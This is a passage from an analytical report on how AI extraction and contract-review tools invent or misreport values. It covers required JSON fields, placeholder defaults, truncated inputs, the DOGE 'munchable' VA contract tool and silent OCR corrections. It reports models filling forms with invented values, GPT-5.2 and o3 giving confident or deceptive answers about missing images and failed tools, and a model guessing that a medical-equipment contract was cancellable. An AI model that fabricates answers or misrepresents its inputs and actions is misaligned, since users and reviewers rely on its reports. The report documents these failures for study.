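Usman then ran five of the open models with constrained decoding, which rules out a refusal in prose. They fabricated in 98 to 100 percent of trials without an escape value, and in 100 percent when they could choose "insufficient evidence" in the closed lists and null in the other fields. No model ever used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Usman reports 203 trials with the escape value available, but the published breakdown lists 40 for each of the five models, or 200.

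The models did use the "insufficient evidence" option 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. A typical answer gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction, but reported insufficient evidence about controversy. Usman infers that the models noticed the option and declined to use it where using it would have meant giving no answer. However, these five models had already invented a reaction in 82 to 100 percent of their prose answers. A simpler explanation is that they probably treated the post itself as evidence of how people felt about it, and had less to go on for controversy. Nine of the 12 uses came from Qwen 2.5 7B and the other three from Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern is weak evidence for a claim about what models notice.

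### Does the form cause the fabrication?

Usman claims that "the form itself causes hallucination". The table supports this for GPT-5.5 but much less for the other models.

Comparing prose with JSON is a less clean test than Usman suggests. The JSON forms ask for several specific items, which gives a model more chances to invent something than a short paragraph does. The scoring also differs, with a language model judging the prose and a program scoring the JSON. Usman checked the judge against a second one, and the two agreed 93 percent of the time. When most answers fall into the same category, that is only moderately better than chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61).

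The two JSON formats make a better comparison because they are scored the same way and differ only in whether the model can report missing evidence. Removing that option raised the fabrication rate from 0 to 100 percent in GPT-5.5 and from 60 to 100 percent in Gemma 4 26B. No other model's rate rose by more than 8 points. Six of the open models were already at 100 percent with the option available, and Sonnet stayed at 90 percent.

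Haiku, by contrast, fabricated less when the fields were required. It invented a reaction in 55 percent of its prose answers and 58 percent of its answers with an escape value. With required fields, the rate fell to zero because it refused to fill in the form at all and explained why.

Most of these models fabricated in every format, so a better schema would have helped little. But GPT-5.5 shows that a form can cause fabrication even in a model that otherwise almost never fabricates on the same question. This matters for document review because a commercial tool is more likely to run on a large vendor model than on one with 3 billion parameters.

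The schema was only in the prompt, so constrained decoding can't explain GPT-5.5's result. The model could have replied in prose, as Haiku did. Usman attributes the difference to training, in which providers treat matching a schema as a strict rule and admitting ignorance as a mild preference. That fits the results, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training.

There are other reasons for caution about applying the percentages to contracts:

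- One researcher ran the experiment, on synthetic items in English. None of them was a contract.
- Usman reached the four vendor models through command-line coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these would have reduced the effect. They could also have increased it, if they told the model to complete its task without objecting.
- Every field that counted was unanswerable, or else every field was answerable. A contract usually contains some of the requested terms and lacks others, and a model that refuses a hopeless form may well fill in a form that it can half complete.
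- Newer models have replaced the Claude models in the test. Anthropic now lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among those that support structured output.

Sonnet behaved in opposite ways on crowds and customers, which is perhaps the best reason not to assume that any of these rates would hold for a liability cap. Someone would have to measure that rate separately.

### When a model refuses the form

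Haiku's refusals were honest, but a program that expects JSON can't parse a paragraph of explanation. It would report an error, just as it would if the model's server had failed. In a review of 1,500 documents, the operator would see a list of failed files with no indication that the cause was a missing clause.

Refusing to fill in any of the form also discards information that the document does contain. The services agreement states its fee, start date and length, and the user would get none of these if the tool refused because the renewal clause was missing.

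Programs often respond to invalid output by repeating the request. OpenAI mentions this as one way developers got the format they needed before constrained decoding. Repeating the request can lead a model that usually refuses to fabricate an answer. Opus filled in the required form with invented values in 13 percent of trials. If each attempt were independent and the program kept only output that matched the schema, discarding refusals, the chance that it would store an invented answer within five attempts would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent.

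On the support tickets, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with one field giving the status as "insufficient_data" and another giving the reason. This was more useful than a refusal in prose because a program could recognize the status and mark the document for a person to check. Usman calls this kind of response a structured refusal and recommends that developers train models to produce it.

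However, Opus made up that format, so software written for the original three fields would still report an error, though the log would contain a readable reason. With constrained decoding, Opus could not have produced its refusal unless the schema already allowed one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both provide machine-readable refusal signals, which they describe as being for safety. When a model declines an unsafe request, OpenAI returns the model's explanation in a separate "refusal" field, while Anthropic sets the stop reason to "refusal" and lets the refusal message override the schema. A developer can't count on either signal to report a missing governing-law clause, because that isn't a safety matter.

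### Placeholders that look like answers

A designer can also decide in advance what the model should write in a required field when the information is missing. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn images, such as documents, charts and screenshots, into JSON. Its prompt tells the model never to hallucinate values and to use a placeholder instead. The placeholder is the schema's default if it specifies one, and otherwise depends on the type of field.

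Applied to fields that a contract schema might include, the rules would give these results for a contract with none of the terms:

| Field | Accepted answer | Placeholder | How a reader would probably take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governing law | Free text | # | Nothing found |
| Expiry date | Date | 1970-01-01 | An error, or a very old contract |
| Cap on liability | Number | 0 | The supplier is liable for nothing |
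| Consent needed to assign | True or false | False | Either party may assign freely |
| Renewal | "automatic" or "by agreement" | automatic | The contract renews automatically |

The "#" is visibly a placeholder, and a programmer would recognize 1 January 1970 as the date from which many computer systems count time. The other three look like real contract terms. The zero cap is also the opposite of the truth, because a supplier with no cap has unlimited exposure.

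For closed-list fields, the rule is to use the first value in the list. For a contract without a renewal clause, the reported renewal term would therefore depend on the order in which a developer listed the options. If "by agreement" came first, every such contract would appear to renew by agreement. The rule does avoid a random guess, and someone who knew about it could treat every "automatic" as suspect, but they couldn't distinguish a default from a genuine automatic renewal by looking at the field alone.

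Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they created the reference answers, so a model that follows the rules can be marked correct for writing the first value of a list for something the image doesn't show. They also built 114,000 training examples with almost the same process, and a model trained on such examples would learn to write the first value even without the prompt.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether enforcing a schema makes the values themselves worse. On about 1,200 items, they compared the providers' structured output features with a prompt that contained the schema. All six models matched the reference values less often with the providers' features, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suggest that enforcement may restrict what the model writes. Part of the gap could instead come from the placeholder rules in the prompt, which specified the placeholders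 used in the reference answers.

### What providers tell developers

The providers' current documentation only partly addresses missing information. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, presents the feature as a way to stop a model from omitting a required field or making up a value outside a closed list. The feature does not stop a model from choosing a false value from the list, which is the more dangerous error in a contract table because it looks valid.

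OpenAI requires developers to mark every field in a schema as required. To make a field optional in effect, the developer has to let it accept null as well as its normal type. For example, the company's 2024 announcement includes a schema for extracting tasks from meeting notes, in which the due date and the person responsible can each be "null if not specified".

The current guide's example is less safe. Its temperature unit can be text or null, but the closed list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both conditions, so null would be invalid. OpenAI presents this as a way to make the field optional, and its own software may accept null there. If a developer copied the pattern into a system that follows the standard strictly, the field would accept only "F" or "C", with no escape value.

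OpenAI's guide warns that a model will always try to match the schema and may hallucinate if the input is "completely unrelated" to it. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence in that case. A contract that lacks one clause is much harder to handle, because most of its text does relate to the schema. The suggested sentence also wouldn't fit in a field that accepts only a fixed list of values, and Usman's results cast doubt on whether an instruction helps when the schema prevents the model from following it.

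In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a team of developers reports that it gave GPT-5.2 an invoice schema and told it to leave every field at its default if it found no meaningful data. When the input was empty or meaningless, the model returned a form full of invented values. The team saw this on OpenAI's testing page but could not reproduce it through the API, so the report is only an anecdote.

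Anthropic's guide includes an example that could easily cause a fabrication. The model has to extract data from a one-line invoice that gives a number, a date and a total of $500. The schema also requires a customer name, which the invoice doesn't contain. Because the field is free text, a model could return an empty string or "not given" instead of inventing a name, but the example doesn't include an instruction to do so.

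The same guide lists three reasons why output might not match a schema: a safety refusal, a response that ran out of space, and inconsistent capitalization. It does not list a required field with no corresponding information, which would not cause a mismatch under constrained decoding.

Across all the strict schemas in one request, Anthropic also allows at most 24 optional fields and at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. Such fields make the grammar much larger and slower to compile. The 26-field contract schema in *A Few Good Clauses* would exceed the first limit if every field were optional and the second if every field accepted null. A developer can split the fields across several requests, or add "not stated" to a closed list as an ordinary text value, which counts towards neither limit.

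Anthropic's suggestions for simplifying an overly complex schema include making optional fields required where possible and having the model supply a reasonable default. This is sensible for program settings, but if a contract doesn't state its governing law, filling in a default means inventing a clause.

Java developers can end up with required fields by accident. Anthropic's software for Java builds the schema from the developer's code and marks every field as required, even those the developer has labelled as not required.

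Anthropic's documentation on tool calls, in which a model fills in the inputs of another program, addresses missing information more directly. It has warned that Sonnet may "infer a reasonable value" when a required input is missing, while Opus is more likely to ask for it. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives a similar warning about Haiku, the model that refused Usman's required form in all 40 trials.

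## How text lost before the model reads it gets replaced

A tool with an escape value in every field can still misreport a contract, because the model may not have received all of it. Text can be lost when the tool shortens a long file, an upload fails, a scan is unreadable, or the search step picks the wrong passages. Sometimes text from another contract gets in. The model answers from whatever it receives, and the reader takes the answer as a statement about the contract.

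Suppose the services agreement is 60 pages long, and clauses near the end specify New York law and cap liability at $1 million. The tool sends the model only the first ten pages, which give the fee, the term and the Delaware addresses for notices. If the model returns "not in the document" for governing law, that is true of the pages it received but wrong about the full contract. If it returns "Delaware" and a cap of "$240,000", the table contradicts the signed contract.

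The second error would not count toward either the false-acceptance rate or the false-rejection rate, because the agreement contains both clauses and the tool reports both as present.

### How far to trust "not found"

Even a perfect model would return some false reports of absence if the tool loses text. Let *p* be the share of contracts that contain a certain clause, and *r* the share of those clauses that reach the model. The tool then returns "not found" for every contract without the clause, a share of 1 − *p*, and for every contract whose clause it lost, a share of *p*(1 − *r*). The share of "not found" answers that are wrong is therefore

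*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

The table applies this to 1,000 contracts, using made-up values. A 30 percent share is about the average for the CUAD questions in *ContractEval*, and 95 percent might suit a clause that nearly every commercial contract has.

| Contracts with the clause | Clauses that reach the model | "Not found" answers | Wrong "not found" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
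| 30% | 90% | 730 | 30 (4%) |
| 30% | 10% | 970 | 270 (28%) |
| 95% | 90% | 145 | 95 (66%) |
| 95% | 10% | 905 | 855 (94%) |

As the third row shows, when nearly every contract has the clause, a tool that loses only one clause in ten is still wrong in two-thirds of its "not found" answers. For a standard clause, then, "not found" is often more likely to mean that the tool lost the text than that the contract lacks the clause, and a reviewer who doesn't know *r* can't tell which it is.

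### Cut-off at a length limit

Every model has a maximum input length, and longer inputs cost more, so some developers shorten documents before sending them. The simplest way is to keep the beginning and drop the rest. The model receives what looks like an ordinary contract that stops, perhaps mid-sentence. Contracts tend to start with the parties, definitions and commercial terms and leave provisions such as governing law until later, so this method removes much the same clauses from every document.

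A tool that reviewed contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) worked this way. Software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote it in March 2025 for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk then ran. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia finished a first version on his second day. The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and a list of the contracts the tool had flagged, and published its investigation in June 2025.

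The tool processed each contract in four steps:

1. It cut the text to the first 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words.
2. It sent this text to a model with a request for ten items, including the supplier, a description of the work and the total value in dollars.
3. It sent the same 10,000 characters again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel because it did not directly support patient care.
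4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave the list to VA staff.

Experts told ProPublica that they could not understand the limit, since OpenAI's models accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

The first request did tell the model to write "Not found" if it couldn't find a piece of information, according to the prompt text in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a ProPublica article reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. But the opening instructions also told it to "always provide" a full description of the supplier, the service and the people who benefit. The model could not follow both instructions for a contract whose first pages lacked those details.

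The cut-off seems to have caused omissions. The model flagged very few contracts as related to diversity, equity and inclusion, although its prompt included an instruction to flag them. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract are very unlikely to contain information about these topics.

### The $34 million contracts

The tool also reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total. Some were actually worth only thousands of dollars, such as $35,000.

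ProPublica describes these amounts as hallucinated, but the causes it gives are more specific. In some cases the tool had an outdated version of the contract, with a misleadingly large amount. In others the model picked an irrelevant number from the page, or the wrong one when the contract gave several dollar values. These differ from pure invention in what a reader would find on checking the text:

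| Cause | What the text contains | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated version | The reported value, stated as the value of the contract | The tool read the wrong file |
| Irrelevant number | The reported value, stated for something else | The model gave a real number a false meaning |
| Pure invention | No such number | The model made up the value |

When the amount comes from an outdated version of a document, the model may have read the page perfectly. No change to the model or the schema would fix that error, because the current amount was in a document the tool never opened. Returning an irrelevant number is closer to silent fabrication. If the first 10,000 characters gave no total value, the model should have returned "Not found", but it filled the field with the nearest plausible figure.

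ProPublica does not say how many of the 1,100 contracts each of these causes affected, and neither of the two it reports obviously explains why so many contracts got the same value. The figure may have appeared in many of the documents, for example as the spending ceiling of a larger agreement under which the VA placed separate orders. Or the model may have tended to produce that figure when it guessed. Finding out would require searching the contracts for the number.

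Extraction was also unnecessary for this field, because the correct values were in public databases such as USASpending, which lists federal contracts. Lavingia acknowledged that his approach led to errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

### From "not found" to "cancel"

In one case the escape value worked, and the model labelled every field of a contract "not found". The tool still reached a harmful result, because at the next step the model marked the contract as "munchable", with the explanation that it was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

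The contract covered maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. The full text described the lifts as critical safety devices. Lavingia's own rules listed "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as work to keep, so the same model might well have spared the contract if given the right passage.

The model saw nothing in the excerpt to show that the contract was for medical work, so it assumed the work was administrative. But the second prompt gave it little alternative. The model could label a contract munchable or not munchable, or "N/A" if the contract modified an earlier one. The prompt had no option for too little information, which is the same fault as the closed list in Usman's support-ticket form.

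This fabrication was only partly silent, because the assumption appeared in the explanation. Someone could have caught the mistake by reading the explanation, but not from the label or the contract's place in the list.

It is unclear how much harm the tool did. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. ProPublica could not establish how many cancellations resulted from the tool, and it does not report that the VA cancelled the ceiling-lift contract.

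Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes are always made" and that he would never recommend running his code and simply acting on its output. He blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and said the VA terminated no contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and that the VA ends a service to veterans that it cannot provide itself only if it has a contingency plan.

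The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers see and how long they have. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. Those accounts predate the tool, so they don't show how staff handled its list.

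Sending the model the whole contract would have prevented this problem, though a document's length can also affect how often a model fabricates.

### Missing files and broken tools

When an upload fails, the model receives only the instruction, the schema and perhaps the file name, such as "Acme services agreement 2026.pdf". It can still give a plausible answer, since Arbel and Hoffman's models predicted hidden clauses well from little more than a contract's title. It may also fill in a form, as an anonymous user on OpenAI's forum reported of an invoice invented from empty input.

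Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, lists other causes of the same result, including scans with no text layer and links that lead to a login page. Hetzscholdt credits the essay to Claude, Anthropic's model, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence of how often these failures happen.

To measure how often its models answer when something is missing, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. An honest response would be that there was no chart to read. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests, states that the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

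In a second test described in the same card, the questions required a web search, but every call to the browsing tool returned an error. This is like a document-review tool whose connection to the contract database has failed. OpenAI classed 61 percent of o3's responses and 11 percent of GPT-5's as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to training. It gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including questions about missing images and tasks with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Both tests closely resemble that training. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 declined 53 percent and o3 declined 44 percent. It is therefore doubtful that GPT-5 learned a general habit of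 noticing what is missing, and a contract that stops after ten pages resembles the training tasks less than a missing image does.

The next models did worse when images were missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, divides the questions by whether the prompt set a strict answer format, such as "Only output an integer".

| Percentage of responses classed as deceptive | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
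| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of declining to answer. This supports Usman's account of required fields with evidence from a much larger developer and a different kind of question. A field for a liability cap also accepts an integer.

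The format accounts for only part of the change. GPT-5.2 answered 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 even when it could say that the image was missing. The strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so testing a form on that model would not have warned a team about the format's effect on GPT-5.2. Both models scored far above GPT-5's 9 percent, but that comparison is less certain because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between the two cards.

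The last row of the table shows why an overall honesty figure is a poor guide to document review. GPT-5.2 misled users much less often than GPT-5.1 in ordinary conversations, but much more often when an input was missing and the format was strict. Those two conditions occur together far more often in document review than in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI's later system cards give more weight to estimates from ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent user conversations, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats the exercise and finds some rates higher and others lower than for GPT-5.4. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from the conversations produced false alarms. A document-review team can learn little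 from these averages about what happens when a file fails to load.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a direct test of whether a model admits that it couldn't search. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable, and OpenAI records whether the final message says so. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. The ratio alone doesn't show how often Astra still fails, since it would be the same for a fall from 50 to 5 percent as for one from 1 to 0.1 percent. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it normally adds to its products to discourage this behaviour.

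Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs a tool the model doesn't have, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other refers to context that isn't there, such as an attachment.

Anthropic published scores for prompts with missing context and prompts with unavailable tools, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations. Mythos Preview scored 93.8 percent on missing context and 84.8 percent on unavailable tools, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8 and 89.5 percent. The models therefore failed on about 6 to 15 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the set. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5.

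All of these tests remove an input completely. The prompt mentions an image or attachment, so the model can in principle notice that there is none. When a tool cuts a contract short, the model still receives a contract and may have no sign that there was more, which should make the loss harder to notice. But the remaining text answers some of the questions, and a model that finds the fee and the start date may be more likely to report that the renewal clause is missing. The published rates are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

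### Unreadable scans

Many older contracts exist only as scans, which are pictures of pages. A tool can convert them to text in two ways. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies characters one by one or in short groups. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, generates a transcript of the page one token at a time.

If a file has no text layer and the tool doesn't run OCR, the model may receive blank pages or only a few stray page numbers, much as if the upload had failed. Ordinary software can at least detect blank input easily by counting characters.

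Partly legible scans are harder to deal with. Traditional OCR often turns a smudged figure into something like "$2?0,O0O", which shows the reader that the page was damaged. If a language model then extracts the figure from that text, it may return a clean "$240,000" with no sign of the damage. A vision-language model can produce the clean figure directly from the smudged scan.

A simple formula shows what an ideal reader would do with a damaged word:

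P(word | image, context) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor on the right measures how well the marks on the page fit each candidate word, and the second measures how likely the word is in that place. On a clear page, the first factor determines the answer. If the page is illegible, every candidate fits the marks about equally well, so the answer depends only on the second factor. A language model doesn't calculate this formula explicitly, but because it is trained to produce probable text, it should also tend to replace illegible words with likely ones.

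Suppose a contract's notice period for termination is either 30 or 80 days, but the first digit is too faded to read, and 97 percent of similar contracts say 30. A model that returns "30 days" for every such contract would score 97 percent on a test, even though it guessed every time and got every 80-day contract wrong.

The method works much less well for names, dates and amounts, which differ from deal to deal. The marks on the page may be the only evidence of whether a fee is $240,000 or $210,000.

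"Not found" would also be a misleading answer for a smudged clause, because the clause exists and a person could perhaps read it from the original paper. The user would know to try only if the tool had a separate code for "unreadable".

Conversion can also damage clean digital files. The converter that Zhao, Pandey and Misra examined had been dropping tracked changes, among other things. If a converter loses the record of a deletion but keeps the deleted words, the model receives a clause that the parties had agreed to remove. It will report that clause as current and can quote the clause's actual wording as support.

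### Passages the search step did not retrieve

A tool that searches a contract before querying the model sends it only the best-ranked passages. A 60-page agreement might be split into 120 passages, of which the model sees five for each field. A "not found" answer is then based on about 4 percent of the document. Those five passages are much better than a random choice, but the answer still depends on whether the search found the relevant text.

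A search can miss a governing-law clause that is a single sentence in a long section headed "Miscellaneous", because the section's other subjects make the passage look irrelevant. A search can also find the clause that sets a cap but miss the figure, if the clause says "the amount stated in Schedule 3" and the search doesn't return that schedule. The model may then use an annual fee from another passage as the cap.

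A ranked search normally returns the top passages even if none is relevant. If the clause that answers the question is absent or the search misses it, the model receives the closest matches instead, such as Delaware notice addresses for a question about Delaware law. These passages are more likely to suggest a wrong answer than the text left after a cut-off, which removes text without regard to the question.

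The model can't distinguish a governing-law clause that was ranked sixth from one that never existed, because its input is the same in both cases. Sending more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also gives the model more similar but wrong passages to draw on. The reader also can't tell whether a clause is absent or the tool didn't search that part of the contract, unless the tool records which parts it searched.

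### Passages from a neighbouring contract

Due diligence tools often store hundreds of contracts in one searchable index. If a search isn't restricted to the contract under review, it can return passages from the others. The risk is greatest when a company has used one template for many customers, because the passages are then almost identical and the right one is hard to pick out. Contracts can also get mixed up without a search if a developer puts several in one prompt to save money.

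Here the model receives too much text instead of too little. Suppose the services agreement has no governing-law clause, but the supplier's contract with another customer has one that specifies Delaware law. The search finds that clause and ranks it first. The model reports "Delaware" and quotes the clause word for word. A careful reader given the same passages would do the same, but the entry is false for this agreement.

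The invented change-of-control clauses in the Mondaq commentary's hypothetical example were a mixture of this kind. A mixture could be harder to trace than a straight copy because no single document contains it.

Such cases lack most warning signs of an invention. The wording is genuine legal drafting, the company name may be right, and a search across the whole collection will find the clause. The quotation will also pass a check against the passages the model received. To catch the error, a program must search for the quotation in the text of the one contract that the table row describes.

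## How inferences are reported as findings

A tool that has the complete text of the right contract can still report things the contract doesn't state. Some of these are sound calculations and others are guesses, but they look the same in a table.

### From copied to invented

The entries a tool could return for the services agreement can be ranked by how closely each one follows the agreement's wording.

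| Type of value | How the tool gets it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied | Repeats the document's words | Annual fee: $240,000 |
| Normalised | Rewrites the same information in another format | Start date: 2026-03-01 |
| Calculated | Applies a rule to values the document states | End date: 29 February 2028 |
| Inferred | Draws a conclusion that the text suggests but doesn't settle | Governing law: Delaware |
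| Invented | Has no basis in the document | Renewal: automatic, for one-year periods |

Calculated values are inferences too, but anyone who applies the same rule to the same inputs will get the same answer. A reader would want to know which values are calculated, inferred or invented, because none of them appear in the agreement.

Normalised values usually need no warning if the reader can see the original words, but otherwise even a change of format can hide a mistake. If the agreement gave its start date as 01/03/2026, a British reader would take it as 1 March and an American reader as 3 January. A tool that returned "2026-03-01" would be using the British reading without indicating that the date was ambiguous.

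*A Few Good Clauses* deals with this by asking for both a normalised answer and the exact passage behind it for each field. The paper comes from the software company Onit, whose own model did worst on currency fields, where the answer often needs converting or adding up. For example, the services agreement would have a total value of $480,000, a figure that isn't in its text. However, the scoring didn't convert currency formats, so it may have marked some correct amounts wrong.

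### The end date and the governing law

The calculation of the services agreement's end date is sound, but it depends on a counting rule. Two years beginning with 1 March 2026 end on 29 February 2028, because the first day counts. A tool that only adds two to the year gets 1 March 2028.

Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) report in *Time as Structure* that choosing the starting event causes more trouble than counting from it. They had a language model extract dates from 41 contracts, along with the links between them, so that ordinary software could compute one date from another. Of the ten links the software could use, a small sample, only three survived a check against the contract's text. In all three, the sentence that gave the period also named the event it ran from. If the services agreement's term started on the date of the last signature, for example, and one party signed three weeks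 late, a correct calculation from 1 March would still give the wrong end date.

Zhyrko and colleagues also asked models whether claims in UK employment cases had met their filing deadlines. In 6 of 21 answers from three GPT models, the verdict contradicted the model's own working by treating a late claim as timely. A reader who saw only the verdict would have had no reason to doubt it.

"Governing law: Delaware" is only a guess from the notice addresses. It appears in the same kind of cell as the end date, which a reader can check by calculating it from two stated facts.

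A guess can also make a later calculation unreliable. Legal systems count time periods differently, so if a tool guessed that Delaware law applied and then used Delaware's counting rule, the end date would depend on that guess.

### Silent corrections

Models don't always copy accurately, even when a prompt tells them to. World Commerce & Contracting, an association for people who manage contracts, published two examples in its article *Can you trust generative AI contract co-pilots?* (2025). Both come from internal research at Catylex, which sells contract-analysis software.

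One signed contract named a party as "Jaris Exhibiton LED Video Services, LLC", with an "i" missing from "Exhibition". Catylex gave a model an image of the page and asked for the party names. The model sometimes kept the misspelling and sometimes corrected it without noting the change.

In the other example, a clause excluded a company's liability for losses caused by the "acts of negligence or omissions" of anyone occupying certain premises. Catylex told the model to supply the clause without changing the wording, but the model returned "acts of omissions or commissions". The new version appears to exclude liability for everything the occupiers do, not only for their negligence and omissions. A client who relied on it might not pursue a claim that the real clause allows.

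The article doesn't name the model or give the number of trials, and Catylex has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are unreliable. The examples therefore show that such changes happen, but not how often.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured silent correction directly. The researchers altered about 5 percent of the characters on 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. Every character was legible, so the systems did not have to guess at smudged or missing text.

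When the letters inside English words were scrambled, most of the vision-language models sometimes restored the original word, but two traditional OCR programs never did. Restored words made up 24 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on the scrambled words and 59 percent of the errors of olmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents. Such errors were rare overall. GPT-5.4-mini got about 3 percent of the scrambled words wrong, which implies that it restored just under 1 percent of them. Gemini-3-Flash restored none, so silent correction isn't inevitable in vision-language models.

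Lee and colleagues then examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The model restored a word only when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. It restored up to 10 percent of short scrambled words but none with eight letters or more. "Exhibiton" has nine letters, but dropping one letter changes a word much less than scrambling it does, so on this account the model would still be likely to correct it.

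OCR models sometimes correct spelling even when told to preserve it. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested OCR systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, with a prompt that told the models to keep the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. Inconsistent correction is arguably worse than consistent correction, because a reader can't assume either that the spelling is original or that it has been corrected.

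Going back to traditional OCR would mean more character errors. On the typical page, the best traditional program got 5.7 percent of characters wrong, compared with 1.7 percent for Qwen 3.6. But Gardella and colleagues warn that a changed name barely affects such scores. WorldCC describes a hypothetical tool that reports "Acme Ventures LLC" when the party is "Ace Ventures LLP". Those names differ by two characters, an error rate of 0.06 percent on a page of 3,500 characters.

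Changing a verb can be as serious an error as changing a name. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, 150 clauses from the CUAD contracts and asked it to list each party's rights and duties. The model often listed a permission as a commitment as well. For example, one clause provided that a party "may terminate" the agreement after a change of control, and the model listed both a right and a duty to terminate.

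Newer models probably still report inferences as findings. Yadav and Gurugubelli wrote a set of checking questions based on the most common failures in their audit. For obligations, one question is whether the extraction has strengthened or weakened the contract's verb, such as "shall" or "may".

Small changes can also accumulate if a tool edits documents as well as reading them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports that three leading models had corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 rounds of editing. A review tool that reads a contract once has far fewer chances to alter it.

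### Outside knowledge in the extraction

Haque and Singh also give an early example of a model adding information from outside the text. A clause referred to the company VirtualScopics as "VS", and the model expanded this to "Vendor Services". The clause contained the word "service" but not "vendor". The model had received only the clause and could not look up the company's name, but it could have correctly repeated "VS".

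Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, tried to count such additions on 3,000 photographed Swedish receipts. They compared GPT-4o with ARIA, an open model, on five fields, including the date, the total and the seller's organisation number. They sorted the mistakes into three groups: failures to identify the requested information, information presented wrongly (such as a misread digit), and answers that were clearly not misreadings of the receipt. They attribute the last group to the models' training data.

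That group contained 103 of GPT-4o's 644 mistakes and 129 of ARIA's 4,858. Each model had 15,000 fields to fill in, so the rate was below 1 percent for both. Of GPT-4o's 103, 94 were in the organisation number field. Blanks made up 98 percent of ARIA's mistakes in that field and 9 percent of GPT-4o's.

Pelgrom and Grahn discarded every case where the answer key was blank, so these figures measure how often a model replaced a value that was on the receipt, but not how often it filled in one that was missing. They also used their own judgement to decide where the replacements came from, since a wrong number doesn't show its source.

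### Interpretations of supplied documents

When a tool answers in prose, it has more room to interpret. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied this from a journalist's point of view. They collected 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers). They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's files. The questions ranged from asking for the main arguments for a ban to asking for specific testimony with page numbers.

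Each tool answered every question using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could not accept 300. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. Faulty answers tended to contain several errors, with an average of four in Gemini's.

Most of the errors were not invented names or numbers, although a few answers contained made-up quotations. Hagar and colleagues describe two main types:

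- Unsupported descriptions of a source, such as a claim that an article was for a general audience or that a filing was for legal practitioners.
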